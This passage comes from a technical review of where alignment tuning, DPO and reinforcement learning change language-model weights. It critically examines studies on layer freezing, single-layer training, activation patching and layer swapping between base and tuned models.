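| Relative change, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, if typical weights are 0.02 in both | 0.60% | 0.50% | Attention |
| Relative change if typical weights are 0.03 in attention and 0.02 in the MLP | 0.40% | 0.50% | MLP |

Absolute change tends to be larger in the block with more weights, while relative change also depends on the size of the starting weights. The averaging method matters too. If researchers compute the relative change for each matrix and then take the mean, the key and value matrices make up half of the attention score, although they hold only a fifth of the attention weights in this model. A claim that reinforcement learning changes attention more than the MLPs, or the reverse, therefore means little unless researchers report what they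 divided the change by. The same applies to the larger MLP change in instruction-tuned Llama models.

Cosine similarity is too insensitive to small changes to settle the question. Both toxicity studies report values of about 0.99 or above between weights before and after DPO, but a cosine of 0.99 can still mean a relative change of about 14%.

The number of weights counted as changed also depends on a rounding threshold. Many checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values are roughly 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so rounding usually erases much smaller updates. Gupta and colleagues found that the last training stage of the 70B Tulu model changed only 1.8% of its stored weights, with a relative change of 0.0016%. Susceptibility didn't change either. The 8B model's relative change was 45 times larger, or about 0.07%. Using a somewhat different formula, Wang measured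 a much larger average change of 4.5% between the 8B model's base and Meta's own tuned version of that base.

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with mid-training in models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens changed more than 90% of the weights, while reinforcement learning on reasoning problems changed about 5%, mostly in the first 200 to 400 steps. Reinforcement learning also left the hidden states almost unchanged, with CKA above 0.998 in the three models tested.

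Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the weights in the same pattern whether or not mid-training had come first, but the gains in performance differed greatly. With mid-training, the average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Without it, reinforcement learning helped most base models much less, and their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, stayed near zero. Even a correctly normalized comparison of attention and MLP weights would therefore not show which of them produced the new behaviour, because the effect of the same amount of change can vary greatly between models.

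## Can training only a few layers match full alignment tuning?

Training only a few layers can match full alignment tuning for some behaviours. Supervised tuning of 30% of a model's weight matrices did as well in conversation tests as LoRA applied to all of them. Preference tuning of a single extra layer came close to full DPO.

### What a successful restricted run proves

Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply their input by one weight, so the output is *b* · *a* · *x*. Both weights start at 1, and training should double the output.

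| Weights trained | Final *a* | Final *b* | Output for *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only *a* | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only *b* | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both, at the same rate | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

If training either of two layers alone is enough to teach a model a behaviour, neither one is individually necessary, even though full training changes both. Researchers test whether a layer has to change by freezing it and training all the others. If the model still learns the behaviour, the frozen layer didn't have to change. Failures are harder to interpret, because training only some layers can also fail when the learning rate is wrong for them.

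A layer can also be essential for a task without needing fine-tuning. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed layers from base models and from versions trained with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. Removing certain layers lowered accuracy on mathematics by up to 80%, and these critical layers were the same before and after every kind of tuning. The models evidently needed these layers for mathematics, but the layers' pretrained weights may already have been good enough.

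### Learning which matrices matter

Shi and colleagues, whose pilot compared training only attention with training only the MLPs, went on to rank individual weight matrices. They call each matrix a "layer", so their 7B models have 225: seven in each of the 32 transformer layers, plus the output head. Their method has four steps:

1. **Train everything.** They train LoRA add-ons on all the matrices until the loss is stable, meaning that further training changes it by less than a small threshold.
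2. **Attach a score to each matrix.** They freeze the model and the add-ons, then scale each matrix's learned change BᵢAᵢ by a score *s*ᵢ. Here *c* is LoRA's fixed scaling constant, and the sigmoid function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

   θᵢ = θᵢ(base) + *c* · σ(*s*ᵢ) · BᵢAᵢ

3. **Learn the scores.** They adjust only the scores, by gradient descent, to minimize the average training loss on the alignment data:

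   *s* = arg min E[L(θ(*s*))]

4. **Rank and retrain.** They freeze the roughly 25% of matrices with the lowest scores and fine-tune the rest.

Learning the scores takes only 128 batches, or about 11 minutes. The paper first defines the mask as a set of zeros and ones with a limit on its size, but the loss in step 3 omits this limit, so nothing pushes a slightly useful change towards zero. The scores mainly reflect how much strengthening or weakening each change would reduce the loss while the others remain active. They don't measure what a matrix could learn by itself.

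Shi and colleagues compared the top 75% of matrices from runs on three datasets: LIMA, No Robots (10,000 examples written by people) and Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000 examples written by GPT-4). They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Across pairs of datasets, the similarity was 0.90 to 0.91 for Llama 2 7B and 0.89 to 0.93 for Mistral-7B.

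Those values make the agreement look stronger than it is, because two random sets of this size would already have a similarity of about 0.6. A similarity of 0.90 means that two rankings agree on about 47 of the 56 matrices to leave out, compared with about 14 by chance. Repeating the LIMA run with different random seeds gave similarities of 0.91 to 0.92, so changing the dataset altered the ranking only slightly more than changing the seed did. Similarity between the Llama 2 and Mistral rankings was lower, at 0.66 to 0.75.

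Shi and colleagues conclude that different alignment datasets teach a model similar capabilities. But the ranking of matrices by importance could also reflect fixed properties of the base model, such as how sensitive its loss is to changes in each matrix. They found a similarity of 0.86 between two reasoning datasets, but on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They could have checked whether the important matrices are related to alignment by ranking one model's matrices on both alignment and reasoning data.

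### Freezing a quarter of the matrices

The table shows scores after training on No Robots, first with all matrices trainable and then with the lowest-ranked quarter frozen.

| Model and method | MMLU | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, full fine-tuning | 45.72 → 45.98 | 6.12 → 6.35 | 4.18 → 4.37 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 44.58 → 45.78 | 5.78 → 5.90 | 4.02 → 4.33 |
| Mistral-7B, full fine-tuning | 61.05 → 61.75 | 6.32 → 6.51 | 4.55 → 4.78 |
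| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 61.95 → 62.14 | 6.25 → 6.42 | 4.68 → 4.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 64.44 → 65.00 | 6.50 → 6.61 | 5.11 → 5.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 64.95 → 65.43 | 6.33 → 6.45 | 4.58 → 4.69 |

Every score in the table improved, and scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, also rose in five of the six comparisons. The conversation gains are only 0.11 to 0.31 points, and some are smaller than the 0.18-point discrepancy in the paper's own MT-Bench scores. Still, the direction is consistent, and Shi and colleagues chose the hyperparameters for the ordinary runs and then reused them for the frozen runs, so the frozen runs had no tuning advantage.

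Most of the ability to learn with fewer matrices doesn't depend on choosing the right ones. In a separate comparison on Llama 2 7B, the researchers froze matrices at random or by position:

| Frozen matrices | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| Random set 1 | 5.72 | 3.96 |
| Random set 2 | 5.62 | 3.89 |
| Nearest the input | 5.58 | 3.71 |
| Nearest the output | 5.65 | 3.99 |
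| Lowest-ranked | 5.90 | 4.15 |

Freezing a random set of matrices lowered scores by at most 0.16 points. Freezing the matrices nearest the input lowered scores the most on both tests, while freezing those nearest the output lowered the Vicuna score slightly and left the MT-Bench score unchanged. The differences are small, but they suggest that conversational SFT depends a little more on changing the early layers than the late ones.

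The researchers also trained only the highest-ranked matrices of Mistral-7B. With 10% of the matrices, the model scored 5.99 on Vicuna and 4.39 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.25 and 4.68 for LoRA on all matrices. With 30%, it scored about the same as full LoRA, at 6.27 and 4.75. That 30% is roughly 68 matrices, which may be spread across many layers, so the result doesn't mean that training 30% of the layers is enough.

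Selecting Mistral's 30% with the ranking from Llama 2 gave only slightly lower scores, 6.11 and 4.60, even though the two models' rankings differ considerably. A random 30% might also do fairly well, but the random tests froze sets of matrices and always left more than 30% to train.

Training only 30% of the matrices reduced memory use in full fine-tuning from about 81,000 to 33,000 MiB. The reduction was smaller for LoRA, which already needs much less memory, from about 33,000 to 29,000 MiB. The evidence that freezing the other matrices also improves reasoning is weak. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.33% to 16.67%, which is one more correct answer on a 30-problem exam.

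### Preference tuning of one layer

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) first trained base models on conversations with ordinary SFT, then applied DPO to only the bottom or top transformer layers and froze the rest. One layer holds less than 3% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhu and colleagues tested mainly on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.

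| Layers of Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 3.06% | 3.6% |
| Top layer | 4.03% | 8.2% |
| Top three layers | 4.05% | 10.4% |
| Bottom layer | 14.94% | 24.8% |
| Bottom three layers | 16.38% | 25.3% |
| All layers | 20.16% | 26.2% |

Training only the bottom layer produced about 69% of full DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 94% of its gain on Arena-Hard. Training only the top layer produced 6% and 20%, respectively. The contrast was similar for Llama-3.2-3B, whose win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 9.49% with the bottom layer trained, 3.52% with the top layer trained and 11.44% with full DPO.

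Because the bottom layer worked so well, Zhu and colleagues also tried adding a new layer beneath it. They copied the first layer and set the copy's attention output matrix and MLP down matrix to zero. At the start of training, the copy added nothing to the residual stream, so the model behaved exactly as before. They then trained only this layer with DPO. Llama-3.1-8B reached 20.45% on AlpacaEval 2 and 24.4% on Arena-Hard, close to full DPO on both. Training only the added layer also came close to full DPO on both tests in Llama-3.2-3B and two Qwen2.5 models.

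The added layer doesn't match full DPO on every measure. In Qwen2.5-7B, both scored 8.21 on the first turn of MT-Bench conversations, but on the second turn the added layer scored 6.70, compared with 7.80 for full DPO and 7.01 before DPO. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference data, which contains only single-turn conversations. Full DPO on the same data caused no such drop, so the added layer seems to generalize less well. Qwen's GSM8K accuracy also fell from 82.2% to 72.7% with the added layer, although Llama's rose from 57.0% to 60.7%. The paper gives no GSM8K scores for full DPO, so it's unclear whether restricted training caused Qwen's loss.

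Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, report the same bottom and top results for Llama-3.1-8B. The two papers share three authors and the numbers are identical, so this is one experiment rather than a replication. The later paper also compares the added layer with LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 5.42% on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO, 22.04% with LoRA (19 million trainable weights) and 25.74% with the added layer (222 million). Many tiny changes, probably spread over every layer, can therefore achieve most of the same gain, so the success of a bottom layer doesn't show that preference learning can happen only there.

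### Freezing regions during reinforcement learning

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) seems to contradict these results. Li, Li and Zhou examined models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text. They divided its 28 language layers into early (0–9), middle (10–18) and late (19–27) regions, then repeated the reinforcement-learning stage of one training recipe, OpenMMReasoner, freezing one region at a time.

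They measured three abilities. The vision score counts questions that the model answers correctly with the image but not with a black image in its place. The vision-to-reasoning score counts problems that the model solves both from the image and from a written description of it. The text reasoning score is accuracy on math problems without images. The table also includes three standard tests of visual math.

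| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Text reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| RL, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| RL, early frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| RL, middle frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| RL, late frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

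Li and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains from reinforcement learning. With those layers frozen, the model kept the full 8-point gain in text reasoning, 6 of the 8 points gained in vision-to-reasoning and most of the small gain on MathVista. It lost the gain on MathVerse, but so did the model with frozen early layers. MathVision had no gain to preserve because ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model worse on it.

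The result for the early layers is more convincing. Freezing them gave a higher score than ordinary reinforcement learning on five of the six measures, so training apparently didn't need to change them. However, the scores for the three abilities are all whole numbers, which would fit tests of about 100 questions each. If the tests were that small, a 2-point difference could come from two questions.

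### Copying regions between checkpoints

Li and colleagues also built hybrids from the SFT and reinforcement-learning checkpoints of the OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1 recipes by copying all the weights in one or more regions, without further training. The table shows each hybrid's score difference from the SFT model in percentage points, calculated from the reported scores, with the recipes in the same order.

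| Regions from the RL model | Vision-to-reasoning | Text reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |
| Early and middle | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Early and late | 0, +11, −5 | −5, +12, +7 |
| Middle and late | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| All | +6, +8, +3 | 0, +2, +7 |

The researchers emphasize that only the hybrid with middle and late layers improved both abilities in all three recipes. But the hybrid with early and middle layers did almost as well, with a slightly higher average gain in vision-to-reasoning and a slightly lower one in text reasoning. The evidence that the late layers matter most therefore rests on differences of a few points in single comparisons.

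The largest gain also went against the proposed pattern. Copying only the early layers of MMR1 raised text reasoning by 19 points, to 79%, though MMR1 itself scored 62%. The gain can't come only from an ability carried over from MMR1, so either the two sets of weights interact in a way that improves reasoning, or the test is very noisy.

The freezing and copying results also come from different test conditions. OpenMMReasoner's SFT model scored 78% on text reasoning in the copying experiment but 26% in the freezing experiment. Reinforcement learning did not improve text reasoning in the copying experiment, but raised it by 8 points in the freezing experiment. It's therefore risky to combine the two experiments into a single account of where the gains come from.

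### Reinforcement learning on text, one layer at a time

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes an experiment close to one-layer reinforcement learning on text. The researchers added one trainable vector, starting from zero, to the residual stream at the output of a chosen layer, instead of training the layer's weights. They trained the vector with verifiable rewards and repeated this for each layer of two models.

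Training a vector at just one layer improved the model for most choices of layer, but none of these vectors matched a set trained at all layers together, which can perform as well as full fine-tuning. The gap is partly due to random sampling, since vectors at several single layers did match the full set when the models always picked the most probable token. The researchers suggest that a single vector promotes the right behaviour but can't make the model confident enough in it. Since training at most layers helped, this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't seem to require one particular layer.

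Zhu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on their added bottom layer, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 32 mathematics problems. The number of correct answers rose from 12 to 15, and to 17 when they averaged the outputs of the original and trained paths. They tested the model on the same 32 problems it had trained on, so it may just have memorized some answers.

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning uses capacity throughout the network. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) studied GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. The 30% of layers with the largest gradient signal carried only 35.7% of the total, close to the 30% they would carry if the signal were spread evenly. Lowering the LoRA rank from 32 to 20 in the layers with the weakest signal reduced test accuracy, although the training reward stayed the same. A layer's gradient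 may therefore be a poor guide to how much capacity it needs.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) proposes training the classifier, or output head, before the rest of the model, and reports that this sped up reinforcement learning. Useful early progress can therefore come from the opposite end of the network to the layer that worked best with DPO, but the result doesn't show that training the classifier alone would be enough.

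### Why bottom layers can work so well

A change in the bottom layer alters the input to every layer above it. In a 32-layer model, 31 frozen layers can respond to the new input, and their attention heads can carry its effects from the prompt to the answer. A change in the top layer has no later layers to work with. If *h* is the state that reaches the top layer, training can only change how that layer responds to *h*:

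output = head(*f*′(*h*))

If the frozen layers have given two prompts almost the same states, the top layer can hardly treat them differently. The bottom layer can change how all the later layers process the two prompts, so it has more ways to separate them. This works only if the frozen layers can already produce the preferred answers given suitable input. Zhu and colleagues started from SFT models, so their result shows this only for the preference stage.

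Supervised training on mathematics gives independent support. *DiaBlo* (2025) introduces a method that trains only certain blocks within each weight matrix. In one experiment, the researchers applied it to eight consecutive layers of Llama 3 8B at a time and tested the results on GSM8K:

| Trained layers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 | 31.63% |

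Training the upper half did much worse, but training the bottom quarter was little better than training the quarter above it. In the LoRA experiments on OLMo 2, middle segments did better on the same test, so the input end isn't always the best place to train. Having many layers above the trained ones seems to help, though the lowest layers may have less useful information to work with.

### Differences between tasks

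The DPO experiments taught chat preferences, while the visual study rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems. These tasks may require changes in different places. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the size and location of weight changes depended strongly on the task and the model. Training on GSM8K changed the weights much more than training on science questions or code. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) finds reasoning-related updates mainly in middle-layer MLPs. It also finds that reinforcement learning makes large changes to the bottom and top layers, but that these changes have little effect on performance. This is consistent with the finding that freezing the early layers did no harm.

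Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because the DiaBlo experiment also used mathematics training and early layers worked best there. The training method may matter more, but the visual and DPO studies also differed in model family and kind of input.

The results conflict partly because the tests differ. Zhu and colleagues trained one layer and froze the rest, while Li and colleagues froze one region and trained the other two. As in the two-weight example, training only the bottom layer can be enough for the model to learn, even though it can also learn with that layer frozen.

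### Untuned learning rates

Zhu and colleagues used one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for all their bottom-layer and top-layer runs. For full DPO they tried several settings and used 5 × 10⁻⁷ on Llama-3.1-8B, a tenth of that rate. The bottom layer might therefore have come closer to full DPO with a better setting. The top layer's rate may have been too high, since training it lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.67, below the SFT model's score on either turn (6.99 and 6.43).

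The later paper, by some of the same authors, shows how much this choice can matter. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Qwen2.5-7B at two learning rates and two values of β, the DPO setting that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

| β | Learning rate | Added bottom layer | Full DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 20.66% | 12.05% |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 17.53% | 25.20% |
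| 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.94% | 6.09% |
| 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 25.74% | 26.94% |

At the higher rate, one added layer appears far better than full DPO. At the lower rate with β at 0.005, full DPO is slightly ahead. That full DPO run scored 26.94%, while the one in the main comparison with the added layer scored 25.20%, so the claim that the two methods are equal depends partly on which full run the researchers chose.

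In Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 17.66% with one added layer to 14.27% with two, under the same settings. Two added layers can represent anything that one can, because the second could keep its initial weights and add nothing. The lower score must therefore come from training rather than from a limit on what the layers can represent. Training could also explain the top layer's lower win rate, although a better learning rate would have to raise it by about 11 points to match the bottom layer's.

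## What happens when tuned layers are put into the base model?

Copying layers between finished models requires no further training, so a badly chosen learning rate can't distort the result. In general-purpose assistants, the tuned late layers lose about two-thirds of their effect when they receive the base model's states instead of the tuned model's, but in a model tuned on mathematics they lose none.

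### Patching one layer at a time

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, argues that preference tuning acts through a few middle layers. The study compares Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its Instruct version on 80 prompts. Each prompt comes with two responses, one of which human annotators preferred for its helpfulness or harmlessness. For a prompt *x*, the score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred response *y*⁺ and the rejected response *y*⁻:

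Δ log p = log p(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log p(*y*⁻ | *x*)

Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with the tuned model's, ran the remaining layers and measured the score again. Replacing states in the middle layers raised the score most, while doing so in early or late layers had little effect. When Chaudhury mixed base and tuned activations, the score rose more as the share of tuned activations grew. Using random noise instead of the tuned states had almost no effect on the score.

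Chaudhury also used LASSO regression, which predicts one quantity from several others while pushing weak coefficients to exactly zero. Here it predicts the gain in score, Y, from the distances between base and tuned states at each layer, X:

minimize ‖Y − X*w*‖² + λ Σ |*w*ₗ|

The LASSO regression gave only layer 8 (counting from 0) a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. Chaudhury interprets this as evidence of a bottleneck in a single middle layer. But the coefficient is negative, so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others, and the distances at neighbouring layers probably correlate strongly because the residual stream carries each change forward. With only 80 prompts, the regression can't establish that layer 8 matters and layers 7 and 9 don't.

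In another experiment, Chaudhury patched only the four strongest directions of the tuned states at layer 9 into the base model. The average score was 161.6 with these directions and 160.3 with the full states. The paper gives the four directions' share of the variance as about 15% in the text but 98.6% in a table. If the higher figure is right, the reduced patch is almost the same as the full one, so it should work about as well.

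A score of 160 is also suspiciously large, since in natural logarithms it corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶⁹ in the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Part of the score may come from the text of the responses. The tuned model's activations on the preferred response raised the score, while its activations on the rejected response lowered it. A patch could therefore favour whichever response it came from, even if it came from a model that had not been aligned. Patching in the base model's activations for the preferred response would test this, but the controls used only noise and patches that put the base model's states back where they came from.

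The weak effect of late patches is also hard to explain. Replacing the states at every position joins the tuned model's lower layers to the base model's upper ones. After the last layer, such a patch reproduces the tuned model except for the final normalization and output head, so it should produce nearly the full difference between the models. If it has little effect, the two complete models must score about the same, and the hybrids with middle-layer patches must overshoot both. Patching only some positions could also explain the pattern, because attention would already have moved the information to other positions by the late layers. Chaudhury doesn't specify which positions were patched.

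Putting base activations into the tuned model instead changed the score very little. Chaudhury concludes that alignment information flows one way, from the tuned middle layers to the output. A simpler explanation is that the tuned model doesn't depend on any one layer's states.

The figures label the tuned model "DPO", while the methods section describes supervised fine-tuning. Meta's Llama 3 assistants generally went through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the result can't be attributed to DPO. The study tested only one pair of small models and has these measurement problems, so it is weak evidence that alignment is located in the middle layers.

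### Why a late effect may depend on earlier layers

A late layer can have a large effect in the tuned model but a small one when put into the base model. Suppose the earlier layers pass on a signal to answer in capital letters, with strength 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model. The base model's late layers leave the signal unchanged, and the tuned model's late layers double it. The tuned late layers then raise the signal from 3 to 6 in the tuned model, but only from 1 to 2 when put into the base model.

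| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers | Gain from tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base earlier layers | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Tuned earlier layers | 3 | 6 | +3 |

Putting the tuned late layers into the base model adds only 1 of the 5 units that separate the two models. Putting in the tuned earlier layers instead adds 2. The last 2 units appear only when both sets of layers are tuned. A researcher who only replaced late layers in the tuned model with base layers would credit the late layers with 3 units, because that swap also removes the 2 units that require both sets.

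Zhou uses the same four combinations to measure upstream dependence in real models. Let Y(earlier, late) be the logit of the token that the tuned model chooses minus the logit of the token that the base model chooses. The effect of the tuned late layers on each kind of input, and the interaction C, are:

Δ(base) = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

Δ(tuned) = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

C = Δ(tuned) − Δ(base)

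In the example, C is 3 − 1 = 2. If C is near zero, the late change works about equally well on either model's states. If C is positive, the late change works better after the tuned model's earlier layers. At the output, Δ(base) corresponds to the first bracket in Wu's formula, which is the change that a layer creates through its own new weights.

The calculation is symmetrical between the earlier and late layers. In the example, the tuned earlier layers add 2 when base late layers follow and 4 when tuned late layers follow, which again gives a difference of 2. A positive C therefore means that the earlier and late changes reinforce each other, but it doesn't show which set matters more.

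### Five base and tuned pairs

Zhou applied the test at points where the two models disagree:

1. **Find a disagreement.** Both models continue the same plain-text prompt, always choosing the most probable token, until their choices first differ.
2. **Build the four combinations.** The state entering the late layers comes from either the base or the tuned model, at every position. The late layers then compute their own attention keys and values from it.
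3. **Use one output head.** All four combinations use the tuned model's final normalization and output head, so differences between the heads can't affect the result.

This choice of test points avoids a weakness of the OLMo 2 transplants, which used an exam that hardly distinguished the models. The prompts were 300 ordinary requests, 150 requests for a particular format and 150 safety prompts. Zhou fixed the start of the late layers in advance at about 60% of the model's depth, for example at layer 19 in a 32-layer model.

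| Base/tuned pair | C (logits) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.253 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.302 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.464 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.847 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.534 |
| Average | 1.680 |

On average, the tuned late layers added 2.439 logits when given the tuned model's states, but only 0.759 logits, or 31% as much, when given the base model's states.

Tuned late layers still change the hybrid's output, but often to a token other than the tuned model's choice. When the late layers received the base model's state, installing the tuned versions changed the most probable token in 48.6% of cases, but made the tuned model's choice the most probable in only 22.3%. When they received the tuned model's state, the figures were 52.9% and 51.3%. Those two should be close, because tuned late layers running on a tuned state are the complete tuned model.

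The interaction doesn't depend on a single choice of where the late layers begin. It stayed between about 1.7 and 1.8 when they began at 40%, 50% or 60% of depth, but fell to 0.84 at 90% and to 0.34 when only the final layer counted as late. Using the base model's output head instead gave 1.704.

However, the first disagreement is an unusually sensitive place to measure the interaction, which was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. The main test also uses plain prompts, so it would miss much of what tuned models do at chat-template tokens.

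Zhou tested whether changing one token can affect a tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K. At a point in an answer where the tuned and base models chose different tokens, Zhou forced the tuned model to use one or the other, then let it finish. Meta's Llama Instruct model was 71.7% accurate with the base model's token and 74.9% accurate with its own. For the final Tulu model, the figures were 78.4% and 80.9%. The hybrids never wrote complete answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would solve problems.

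### Seven models tuned from the same base

Training can make changes in the late layers more or less dependent on changes in earlier layers, even when the base model is the same. Zhou measured C in seven models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts for each and counting layer 19 onward as late.

| Tuned model | C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (mathematics) | −0.535 |
| Tulu SFT | 0.458 |
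| R1-Distill (reasoning) | 1.391 |
| Meta Instruct | 1.570 |
| Hermes-3 (general assistant) | 1.646 |
| Tulu DPO | 1.732 |
| Tulu Final | 2.202 |

On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers added 3.430 logits when they followed the base model's earlier layers and 3.275 when they followed OpenMath2's own. The interaction of −0.154 isn't clearly different from zero, and weak late layers can't be the reason. Their large effect didn't depend on tuned earlier layers, perhaps because the base model already computes useful candidates for the next step of a solution.

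Even OpenMath2's late layers depend on the 19 pretrained layers before them, so they aren't strictly self-contained, but they don't depend on OpenMath2's changes to those layers. The measure also covers only one token at a time, so it gives little evidence about whether the hybrid could finish a problem.

These differences can't be traced to a single cause. The descendants have different training histories, and their predictions diverge from the base model's at different tokens, so the same prompts don't produce identical test cases.

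To test whether any extra training would produce a positive interaction, Zhou continued pretraining two more copies, one on code and the other on biomedical text. Both learned their subject, with prediction loss improving by 4.66% and 4.81%, but their interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and 0.018. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical copy's interaction was 0.283. These controls are less informative than OpenMath2 because Zhou doesn't report the size of their late effects, and an interaction can be near zero simply because the late layers barely changed.

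### Learning the same answers from different cues

Zhou tested one possible cause by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to answer in plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One version of each model received an ordinary instruction naming the format, while the other received an invented code, such as "::DAX::", that had no meaning before training. Both versions had the same questions, correct responses and number of updates. Each run used 1,928 training examples, with three random seeds for each version.

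| C (logits) | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary instruction | 0.825 | 0.370 | 1.577 |
| Qwen, invented code | 3.877 | 9.874 | 5.712 |
| Qwen, difference | 3.053 | 9.504 | 4.134 |
| Llama, ordinary instruction | −4.547 | −6.220 | −3.817 |
| Llama, invented code | −2.453 | −2.499 | 2.910 |
| Llama, difference | 2.094 | 3.721 | 6.727 |

The invented codes raised C by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. Every version used the requested format on at least 99.8% of held-out prompts, and the total size of the weight updates was similar. The difference therefore isn't due to one version failing to learn the task.

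Zhou suggests a routing explanation. The base model's earlier layers can already recognize a request for JSON, so tuned late layers can use their output. The earlier layers can't recognize what "::DAX::" requests without training, and if they learn this translation, the late layers come to depend on it. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't identify which layers or heads do the translating.

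The negative values for Llama mean that the tuned late layers add less after the tuned state than after the base state, as would happen if the tuned earlier layers had already produced most of the effect. For two Llama seeds, the invented code reduced this overlap without making C positive. So it would be misleading to say that every new cue makes late layers rely on tuned earlier ones.

The size of the effect on Qwen is also uncertain. Zhou changed the comparison token during the analysis because the original method had picked the same token for both versions in only 2 of 468 pairs. Scoring only the correct token, which requires no comparison token, gives an average difference of 2.15 on Qwen (95% interval 0.06 to 5.05) and 4.13 on Llama. The direction is the same as with a comparison token, but the Qwen estimate is less than half as large as it was with one.

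### Combining language and mathematics models

Some hybrids work well despite these dependencies. *Beyond Learning* (2026) reports that moving selected modules between base and instruction-tuned Gemma models consistently improved the receiving model when it could write long answers. The gains could level off when answers had to be short and the two models started with similar scores.

Researchers have also combined layers from two models tuned for different purposes. In an early example, *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues tuned some copies of Llama-3.1-8B on English mathematics problems and others on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. The mathematics models changed mainly in the upper half of the network, while the models tuned on other languages changed most in the attention weights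 of the first and last few layers.

Bandarkar and colleagues reset the first five and last two layers of the mathematics models to their pretrained weights. The models kept their gains in mathematics, so those gains didn't depend on the changes to these layers. The researchers then made hybrids by putting layers from the language models in those positions. The table gives average accuracy on translated grade-school mathematics problems, with nine hybrids for each language.

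| Language | Base model | Language models | Mathematics models | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.5% |

The hybrids did better than the mathematics models in Swahili and Telugu, where the base model was weakest, and worse in the other two languages. The swap clearly combined the two kinds of training in some cases, but the default version averaged 32.7% across all four languages, the same as the mathematics models.

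Bandarkar and colleagues also tried averaging the two models' weights in the layers around each join to make the change less abrupt, but this brought no significant benefit. They suggest this is because the models had not trained long enough for their hidden states to diverge much. Official assistants go through far more training, so their layers may be harder to combine.

### Moving safety training between languages

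Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, applied the idea to safety. They tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,000 English safety examples and other copies on 70,000 to 80,000 general examples in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They tested the models on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and used other language models to judge the answers.

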